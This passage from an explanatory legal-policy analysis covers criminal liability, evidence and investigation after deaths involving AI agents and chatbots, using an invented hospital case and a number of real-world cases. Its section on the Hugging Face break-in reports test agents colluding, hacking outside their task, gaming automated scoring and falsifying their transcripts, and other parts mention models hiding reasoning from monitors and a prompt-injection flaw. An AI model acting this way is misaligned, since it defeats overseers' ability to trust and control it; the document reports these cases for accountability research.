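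The trust's purchasing board would almost certainly count as senior management, but the guidance about which alerts to open might not have come from anyone senior. If the vendor is a small firm that sells little else, its product lead probably plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. In a company with fifty products, the product lead might not. Releasing a new model normally needs approval from the top of an AI company, so the senior management element might be easiest to prove against the developer, though the developer's duty is the hardest to establish.

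**A gross breach.** On the invented facts, each organisation has a reasonable defence. Different facts could change that.

| Organisation | In its defence | What could make the breach gross |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital trust | The agent missed fewer follow-ups than staff in the pilot. | Staff had reported wrongly closed alerts, and managers left the guidance unchanged. |
| Vendor | Clinicians approved 98% of closures, and closed alerts stayed on a daily list. | Trial records showed that some of the rejected closures would have endangered patients. |
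| Model developer | The new version did better on almost every test, and customers received advice to run their own. | An internal test had shown more tasks wrongly marked as finished, and managers released the model without telling customers. |

The vendor looks the most exposed, because its 98% figure means that clinicians rejected 20 of every 1,000 closures. Some of those rejections may have been trivial, but the product lead could only know by reading them. Removing the human check without first finding out what clinicians had caught would be hard to defend.

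A jury might also blame the trust for accepting updates without a fresh pilot. NHS standards require hospitals to assess the clinical risks of health software before using it and when it changes, and a companion standard binds manufacturers. But another pilot might not have found the fault. Suppose, as before, that the old model wrongly closed 2 alerts in every 1,000 and the new one 3. The number of alerts needed for each version is roughly

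n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two error rates, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That comes to about 39,000 alerts per version, and somebody would have to check how the agent handled each one. This is too much for a three-month pilot in one hospital. The vendor could do it far more easily by running old alerts from all its customers through both versions, so a jury could reasonably expect more of the vendor than of the trust.

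**Causation.** Each organisation could argue that somebody else's later mistake caused the death. English courts seldom accept this. In a 1991 case, a man shot another in a fish and chip shop, and the victim died two months later after doctors missed a complication of his treatment. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, because later negligence breaks the causal link only if it is so independent of the defendant's act, and so potent in causing the death, that the defendant's contribution becomes insignificant. A clinician who followed guidance and left a record unopened would fall far short of that test. The trust's failure to run a second pilot would not break the link between the vendor's conduct and the death either. The developer's advice to run checks would help it to show that it had taken care, but customers often ignore such advice, so a customer's failure to follow it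 would probably not break the link.

Proving that the link existed at all would be harder, since the error rates alone could not make a jury sure that the update caused this closure. Rerunning the woman's own record through both models could help. If the old model left the alert open in all of 100 reruns, its true chance of closing the alert is probably below 3%. If the new model closed it in 60 of 100, the update would account for about (60 − 3)/60, or 95%, of such closures. That might be enough for a jury, if the old model still existed and the reruns matched the conditions on the day.

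In this invented case, prosecutors would probably charge none of the three organisations. A jury could combine the failings of the trust's senior managers, but it could not add those of managers at the vendor or the developer. This is probably the Act's biggest limitation for deaths involving AI, where the decisions are often spread along a supply chain.

### Health and safety law

Health and safety charges would be easier to prove because exposing people to a risk is enough, and every patient whose alerts the agent handled was arguably exposed. The Health and Safety Executive treats AI software used at work as covered by existing law, chiefly the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The argument would be about whether the organisation had done everything reasonably practicable.

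The trust would reply that the agent missed fewer follow-ups than its staff, which is a good reason for using the agent but leaves open whether someone could reasonably have made it safer. The alert specified a test within a week, and the agent accepted one seven weeks away. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the two dates and passed any mismatch to a person. A jury that might hesitate to call the omission "truly, exceptionally bad" could easily decide that the check was reasonably practicable.

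Different authorities would handle the hospital and the vendor. In England the Care Quality Commission normally takes the lead when patients come to harm. It can prosecute a hospital for unsafe care, but its powers cover care providers and would not extend to the vendor. The Health and Safety Executive could consider prosecuting the vendor under either the general duty to the public or the duties on designers and suppliers of articles for use at work. Software alone may not count as an "article", and a developer based abroad could dispute that the 1974 Act applies to it at all. A conviction would still leave the family without a finding that anyone had killed her, as happened to Alice Figueiredo's family.

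### When someone chooses to kill

In many chatbot cases the immediate cause of death is a deliberate human act, which makes manslaughter much harder to prove. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man in his hostel, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. By the same reasoning, an adult's decision to kill himself or someone else after talking to a chatbot would normally break the causal link between the company and the death.

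The causal link may survive if the person's choice was not free and informed, as a court might find for a child or for someone whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged. Suicide also does not necessarily break the link when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A psychiatric hospital has such a duty towards a suicidal patient, which is why prosecutors could charge the trust responsible for Figueiredo's ward.

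Much depends on whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty of this kind. English law rarely requires people to protect strangers from themselves or from each other unless they have taken on some responsibility for those strangers. A family could argue that a company takes on that responsibility by marketing a chatbot as emotional support and scanning its conversations for signs of suicide. OpenAI is contesting a related duty, to warn the police, in the Tumbler Ridge suits. If courts inferred a duty from monitoring, companies would have a reason to monitor less, so it would be better for Parliament to settle the question directly.

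Other offences avoid the causation problem. In England and Wales it is a crime to encourage or assist suicide, even if nobody dies. But the defendant must intend to do so, and a company's staff hardly ever will. Prosecutors in Florida face much the same difficulty.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, faces murder charges. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Uthmeier said Ikner's chat logs showed that he had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The investigation later expanded to include the killing of two doctoral students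 at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the legal theory. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier said that if a person had been on the other end of the conversation, prosecutors would be charging them with murder. This theory appeals to prosecutors because an accomplice need not have caused the death, so the gunman's own decision to shoot is no obstacle.

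The obstacle is intent, which Ramsden and Loring (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, treat as the central difficulty in the case. American courts generally require an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, and knowing about it is not enough. The Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* cites a 1967 California case in which Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service, knew that some of his customers were prostitutes but gave them no special help. The court held that he was not their accomplice.

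Just Security compares two later federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Several Backpage executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The guide draws three considerations from these cases: how specific the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. The answers Ikner allegedly received were specific, which favours the prosecution. The other two considerations favour OpenAI, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, nearly all of them for lawful purposes.

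Uthmeier's comparison with a person also overlooks who knew what Ikner was asking. Someone who had read all of his questions might have realised what he was planning, and a jury could infer from their continued help that they wanted him to succeed. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting. ChatGPT processed the questions, but the law does not treat it as having a guilty mind, and the employees who could have one probably did not know about the questions. The case therefore comes close to a responsibility gap if prosecutors look only at the conversation.

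OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources, that it did not encourage anything illegal, and that the company contacted the police about the account after the shooting. The public availability of the information does not by itself answer an accomplice charge, because a friend who looks up public facts in order to help a murderer is still an accomplice. It is more relevant to whether ChatGPT made any difference.

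Uthmeier has also said he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". That inquiry into earlier decisions suits a charge of recklessness or negligence better than the accomplice theory. Law professors told AFP that those would be the most plausible charges, according to Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* One of them, Matthew Tokson, thought that in practice prosecutors would need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. Indiana prosecutors made a similar argument after three people died when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. They said Ford's executives had known about the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. A homicide charge based on recklessness would also raise the causation problem again, since prosecutors would have to prove that the company was a cause of the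 deaths.

The April subpoenas asked for OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, going back to March 2024, and for lists of its managers and employees. The published requests do not mention tests of how ChatGPT responded to people planning violence. Those tests would probably be the best evidence of what the company knew, though prosecutors may have asked for them since.

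Uthmeier also argues that the questions should have prompted a warning to the police. Eugene Volokh, a free speech law specialist, asked how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes, according to WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026).

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product, and target those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations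 with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), nobody had drafted the legislation yet, and legislators could not consider it before March 2027 without a special session.

The plan's most important omission is a state-of-mind requirement. If a company were guilty whenever its chatbot helped with a crime, prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could be convicted. That is a severe rule for a product that answers questions from millions of strangers. A defence of reasonable precautions, like the one in British health and safety law, would make the rule fairer but still require the company to explain what it had done. The plan would also not cover cases like the closed alert, where no user committed a crime. It could not apply to the 2025 shooting either, because the US constitution forbids retrospective criminal laws.

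As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor its staff appear to have been criminally charged. Florida's civil case has moved faster. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and in late September Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court to stop the company's development work, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

### Laws that decide who is responsible in advance

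For automated vehicles, Britain and France have set out who will be responsible for the driving before the car goes on the road, rather than leaving prosecutors to search for a culprit after a crash.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the company that made it or developed its software, which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They must still be fit to take over, and they lose this immunity if the car signals them to take control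 and they don't do so in the time allowed. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

If an authorised car runs a red light and kills someone, the company does not face a charge of causing death by dangerous driving, as a human driver could. The regulator can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act keeps criminal penalties mainly for companies that withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. If the information concerned a danger that then killed someone, the individuals responsible can face up to 14 years in prison. The company could also still be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter.

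This partly removes the advantage of ignorance. A company that has never measured a risk has no information to withhold, but it must still produce evidence of safety to get its authorisation. The Act also comes close to what Thompson recommended for organisations, by ensuring in advance that somebody has the job of preventing the next failure.

Under a 2021 change to French traffic law, a driver is not criminally responsible for what an approved automated system does while it is in control and the driver is using it as intended. If someone dies during that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but only if prosecutors prove that it was at fault. The rule therefore settles whom to investigate but leaves the courts to decide the harder question of what counts as careless. Leaving that question open may matter less in France than it would in England, because ordinary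 negligence is enough to convict a French company, as the case against Airbus and Air France showed.

Both systems still depend on the driver taking over when the car requests it. Giannini and Kwik, who analysed the British proposals before they became law, argue that officials should test these requests on real drivers to find out whether people can regain control in time. Otherwise the moral crumple zone would remain for the few seconds after a request. The new immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because she was supervising a test vehicle that nobody had approved to drive itself.

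Singapore's proposals are broader and cover AI systems in general. A law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law published them as options in 2021, and they remain proposals. One would punish people who create or use a program so carelessly that it endangers others. Another would punish people who fail to take reasonable steps once a program under their control starts to cause harm, even if they were not careless in creating it. The committee also considered duties modelled on workplace safety law. The offence of failing to act would suit AI agents well, because a company can often correct or switch off an agent after the first warning. It would not have helped the woman in the hospital case unless somebody had noticed an earlier wrongful closure.

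Britain could extend the authorisation model to hospital software. The vendor would have to show that its agent handled alerts at least as safely as competent staff, and would be responsible for its performance after approval. Clinicians who followed the rules for checking the agent would be immune. But as Giannini and Kwik point out, the producer of an AI system is not a single entity. An authorised vendor would be responsible for a model that another company had built and could replace. It would need a contract entitling it to notice of every update and letting it refuse updates until it had tested them.

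## What evidence would investigators of a fatal AI agent failure need?

To judge who was at fault in the hypothetical hospital case, investigators need to know why the AI agent closed the alert. Its note, "follow-up booked", isn't enough to establish this. The agent may never have looked up the date of the blood test, or it may have retrieved the date and closed the alert anyway. Three organisations each hold part of the evidence that would show which happened, and some of that evidence exists for less than a second.

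### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods that aviation investigators use to trace a crash from a pilot's slip back to the conditions behind it. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

- System factors come from how companies built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting the model to its users and tools.
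- Contextual factors come from the particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out its choice wrongly.

The system and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and those errors lead directly to the incident. "Cognitive" here refers to observable flaws in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

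In the hospital case, the new model's tendency to treat tasks as finished and the lack of any code to compare the two dates are system factors. If the booking system described the cholesterol check only as "blood test", that is a contextual factor. The cognitive error could be any of the four types. The agent might have checked that a test was booked without looking up its date or type. It might have retrieved "cholesterol, seven weeks" and treated that as the test the alert called for. It might have noted the mismatch in its reasoning and closed the alert anyway. Or it might have decided to mark the alert as doubtful and then sent the wrong command.

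Each of these suggests a different remedy. Better labels in the booking system would help with some of them, but not with a wrong command.

Ezell and colleagues also match the causes to the records that would reveal them. Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the agent, including any reasoning it wrote down. System documentation describes the model and each change to it. Information about tools shows, for example, what the booking system could return. The model's written reasoning, its actions, and details such as timestamps can help reveal all three kinds of cause, whereas documentation about a tool bears only on the context. An investigator who could have only one of these records should therefore choose the activity log.

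Public information is seldom enough to explain why an AI agent failed. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published information whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

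### What each organisation holds

| Organisation | Records it probably holds | What would go first |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital trust | The woman's record, the alert, the daily list, the log of which entries staff opened, the guidance to staff, the pilot results and the contract | Her record as it stood when the agent read it, because staff kept adding to it |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions and code, its log of actions, the results of the trials and complaints from customers | The detailed logs, which cost money to store and contain patients' data |
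| Model developer | Both versions of the model, its training records and test results, and perhaps a copy of what the agent sent and received | That copy |

The developer's copy might not last long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it detected a breach of its rules. The woman died nineteen days after the agent closed the alert. A developer with the same policy would delete its copy eleven days after she died, probably before anyone had connected her death with software.

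There may never have been a copy of the logs, because OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers choose to have nothing stored, and a company that handles patients' records has good reason to ask for that. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making financial decisions. Medical work would surely qualify too, although the logs would contain many people's medical details, so a theft would do more harm.

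### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that will vanish soonest before they collect anything else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for AI systems, starting with the shortest-lived:

1. The contents of the chips' memory while the model is running
2. The full text put together for the model, including its instructions and any records it retrieved
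3. Messages in transit between the agent and its tools
4. The working memory of the computers that run the agent
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The documents or database that the agent searches, which people keep updating
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and any memory it keeps between tasks
8. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine how it behaves
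9. The training data and the history of how the company built the model

In the hospital case, the first four would have disappeared long before the woman died unless someone had already set up a system to record them. An investigator can't recover them later. So the vendor's decision years earlier about what its software should log may determine whether anyone ever learns why the agent closed the alert.

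The weights and the training history last longest, but only the developer has them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence best able to explain an incident is therefore often the hardest for whoever was harmed first to reach. The order is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on a large set of real investigations. Positions in the middle of the list also depend on a company's settings, because an agent's saved actions may outlast the database it searched or disappear within a week.

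### With and without the model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights and the training data. One with grey-box access has the logs, instructions and tool records but not the model itself. One with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs.

An invented example shows how access affects what an investigation can establish. An AI agent working as a financial adviser begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the agent has grey-box access. It can show that its own documents and safety checks don't explain the behaviour, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The model's developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples, with high confidence. An outside regulator can show that the agent behaves badly but not why, and the developer has updated the model by the time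 the regulator starts work.

A coroner would start in much the same position as that regulator, but would also have the trust's records. Those would show what the alert said, which test someone had booked, and when the alert closed. They probably would not show what the agent retrieved before closing it, but the vendor's logs should. The developer could also compare the two versions of its model, or look for the change in training that made the new one quicker to treat tasks as finished.

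White-box access would not be enough on its own, because a developer that has the weights may no longer have the text the agent worked from. Without that text, it can study only the model's general tendencies. The methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples are also approximate, and outsiders find the results hard to reproduce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators should treat the results as indications of a cause, not as proof.

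### Why a replay may not repeat the act

Rerunning the woman's record through both versions of the model might show whether the update mattered, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the new model would wrongly close this particular alert one time in fifty. There would be about a 13% chance that the error never appeared in a hundred reruns (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so a few reruns in which the alert stays open would be very weak evidence that the update didn't matter.

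The conditions also have to match those on the day. The woman's record now shows that she has died, so someone would have to restore it to its earlier state. The booking system may have changed, and the developer may have retired that version of the model. Some services also send requests to different versions without telling the customer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need a verifiable, timestamped record tying each action to the exact model, settings and information behind it. They call this model version attestation and describe it as missing from current practice. Without it, a coroner watching a demonstration would have to take the company's word that it used the same model.

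Reruns are also useful for testing explanations. An investigator could change the label on the booking from "blood test" to "cholesterol check" and see how often the agent still closes the alert. If the closures stop, the vague label probably contributed. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reports that this kind of test is by far its researchers' most effective way of checking an explanation. They warn that the results can be hard to interpret, since a new label might change the length or tone of the text as well as its meaning. There is usually no known right answer to check against, so they look at whether several different methods agree.

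### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A line such as "a test is booked, so nothing more is needed" would suggest that the agent never checked the date. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than reading only its actions and answers.

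But Ezell and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. An investigator should treat it roughly like a witness's statement and check it against other records, as the NTSB did with Rafaela Vasquez's account.

Written records of a model's reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning in this way, even when told that they were being monitored. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post,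 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that help people oversee models are weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI is mainly concerned with catching an agent before it does harm, but investigators rely on much of the same evidence afterwards. In a case like the closed alert, agents' growing ability to work without writing out their reasoning probably matters more than their ability to disguise it, because nothing suggests that the agent had anything to hide. It was handling a routine task and may have written one line about it or none.

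Investigators might also get evidence from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These disappear almost immediately, but a developer that kept both the weights and the exact text could recompute them. The randomness that makes a replay unreliable matters much less here, because the developer would feed in the words the model actually produced instead of having it choose them again. Researchers might then find signs that the model had detected the seven-week gap, but experts would still have to interpret those signs, and I doubt a coroner's jury could do much with them.

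### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Nobody died, but investigators have published more about the agents' behaviour than they have for any fatal case. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

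OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access they had. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two OpenAI had planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

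The agents' reasoning gave the researchers considerable evidence of motive. Many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly and were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, reports in a short summary that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents.

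The agents' reasoning alone would have misled the researchers on one point. The agents believed that the scoring would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Only someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could tell they were wrong. In the hospital case, if the agent's reasoning mentioned a rule that any booked test was good enough, an investigator would likewise need the vendor's instructions to find out whether the vendor had written that rule or the model had made it up.

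OpenAI had closed off access to the model responsible for most of the activity, so METR could not run it under different conditions to see whether the agents behaved differently. Some agents had also learned to make their own transcripts show false results, which the researchers found in about 7% of the transcripts. These examples were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones it had missed.

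The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on AI models to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. METR calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable". The main one had itself played a small part in the attack. In one case an analyst's summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined interest.

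A death like the one in the hospital would be much easier to analyse, because the record of one closed alert might run to a few pages. A coroner could read those in an afternoon, but the main difficulty would be obtaining them.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The seven agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says any other important removals are noted there. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that, while editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the findings on the forum LessWrong, argued that an investigation on these terms was not truly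 independent. One wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after a crash.

### Which laws require a report?

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident, which includes a death that the system caused directly or indirectly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as ten days for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen for other incidents. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.

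Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. An inquest can end much more than six months after the death, as Leo Barber's did, so a company could lawfully delete the logs before the hearing.

Under the 2024 text, Article 73 applied from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules on those systems until December 2027 for most and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty probably has little to apply to. Even after that, if the AI system is itself a medical device, its provider will report deaths under medical device law instead. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to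 report serious incidents.

None of this would cover the woman in the hospital case, because she died in England. If the vendor's agent counts as a medical device, British rules in force since June 2025 give the manufacturer ten days to report a death to the medicines and devices regulator. The vendor might argue that its agent only does administrative work, which would be a weak argument for software that decides whether a dangerous test result needs attention. But the vendor would be the first to decide whether to report the death.

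California's law for developers of the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
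- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The closed alert does not fit any of these well. Neither does Luca Cella Walker's death, since a chatbot that answers a question it should have refused is not obviously out of control. The Hugging Face break-in is also a debatable case, because it injured nobody and the agents aimed their deception mainly at the automated scoring.

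New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. California's list is broader, but it is still aimed at disasters, and a death caused by an ordinary mistake would usually fall outside it.

### What the laws leave out

Even a perfect activity log would not show why the developer, the vendor and the hospital's board made three of the four decisions behind the closed alert. The framework of Ezell and colleagues has the same weakness. Its three categories describe the agent and its surroundings, whereas the aviation method that inspired it has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation's influence. Change logs record what a company altered, but not who objected to the change.

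Investigators would need the release decision and the names of those who approved it, tests that staff proposed and managers declined, customer complaints, and warnings from employees. Sidhu and colleagues say monitoring should preserve such organisational records, including approvals and the risks a company chose to accept. But the European Commission's draft form for reporting an incident begins with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves fuller explanations to a later report that the company also writes.

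A company's own report on an AI failure can leave out evidence that investigators would need. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the agents' activity during the break-in and explains why safeguards failed, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check its main findings. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, points out that the report contains essentially none of the agents' own words and nothing about the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. After a death, any manslaughter case would centre on what those employees knew.

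Companies have mixed incentives to keep such records. A memo warning that a new model closes tasks too readily could help convict a company that ignored it, so a company that fears prosecution may avoid putting such warnings in writing. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough documentation. But a company defending itself against a British health and safety charge would need records of its tests.

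Records of near misses are missing too. If a nurse had noticed a wrongly closed alert a month earlier and reopened it in time, that would have been a valuable warning, but neither the EU's definition nor California's would have required a report, because nobody came to harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents, so a hospital that makes it hard for staff to report a bad closure may lose evidence that no log contains.

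METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that governments make companies disclose severe incidents. A vendor that could not claim on its insurance without logs would probably keep them. But the report would go to the insurer, and a coroner would have to know it existed to ask for it.

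## Should deaths involving AI go to coroners, a specialist body or both?

After a fatal AI failure, the developer or its insurer may know more than the coroner who has to explain the death. Parliament could give coroners more power to obtain that information. Alternatively, it could give the technical questions to permanent investigators, as it does for air crashes. It could also rely on hospitals to review their own failures and on ministers to call a public inquiry after a disaster.

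| | Coroner with stronger powers | Standing no-blame investigator | Review inside the institution | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The law, after a suspected unnatural death | The investigators' choice, including after a near miss | A report from staff, or a monitoring system | A minister's decision |
| Who can compel evidence | The coroner, though rarely from abroad | The investigators, with criminal penalties | Nobody, beyond the institution's authority over its own staff | The chair |
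| Who must answer | Anyone who receives a PFD report, within 56 days | Whoever the law names, if it names anyone | The person assigned to each corrective action | Nobody by law, though governments normally respond |
| Who checks later | Nobody at present | The investigators, if the law gives them that job | The institution's safety committee | Nobody, unless MPs or ministers take it on |

### Coroners with stronger powers

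The strength of an inquest is that nobody has to decide whether the death deserves one. The woman's death in the invented hospital case would get a public hearing even if every official involved thought the software had worked well, and her family could question the witnesses. The duty to hold an inquest also covers deaths involving any kind of product, from a warehouse robot to a companion chatbot, so nobody has to define AI.

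Stronger powers for coroners might include a serious penalty for ignoring a demand for evidence, and access through Ofcom to the data of adults as well as children. Coroners might also get money for technical experts, and someone could check whether the recipients of their Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) reports had kept their promises.

But a coroner with extra powers would still need to know what to ask. When the coroner at Luca Cella Walker's inquest said he felt unable to act on AI, he seemed to lack expertise more than power. England and Wales have about 75 coroner areas, funded by local councils. A coroner who handles a death involving an AI agent once every few years will not learn much about how agents fail, and the next case will probably go to someone else.

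### Inspectors of automated vehicle incidents

Britain has already legislated for specialist investigators of one kind of AI. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Their main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks from authorised self-driving vehicles, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose".

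An inspector can investigate an incident that hurt nobody, as long as it arose from the presence of an authorised vehicle on a British road and could have caused injury or damage. The vehicle need not appear to be at fault. Inspectors can also look at incidents elsewhere, such as in a depot, that could lead to one on the road. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government's December 2025 call for evidence, gives a misread sensor and a pattern of near misses across a whole system as examples.

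The inspectors' powers are much stronger than a coroner's. They can order anyone to hand over information or to leave evidence untouched. They can search premises and seize documents, normally with a warrant. If the police are investigating the same incident, an inspector can insist on interviewing a witness before the police do, even if that witness is a suspect. Obstructing an inspector, or knowingly or recklessly misleading one in answer to a formal demand, carries up to two years in prison. Ignoring a coroner's notice risks only a small fine.

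Inspectors' reports can also be franker than an inquest's conclusion. An inspector may publish findings from which readers could infer blame, as long as the report contains no opinion on blame.

The inspectors' recommendations will not be binding, according to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. A "data-sharing firewall" will keep the inspectors' evidence from the regulator that penalises companies, so the regulator will have to collect its own. The Act leaves ministers to decide how inspectors should follow up their recommendations.

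None of this is operating yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks section 61, which sets out the inspectors' purpose, as "prospective", meaning not in force. In June 2026 the government was still consulting, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, still expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The inspectors would have nothing to inspect until the government authorises a vehicle. Even then, test vehicles without authorisation would be outside their remit, so they could not have investigated a crash like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg.

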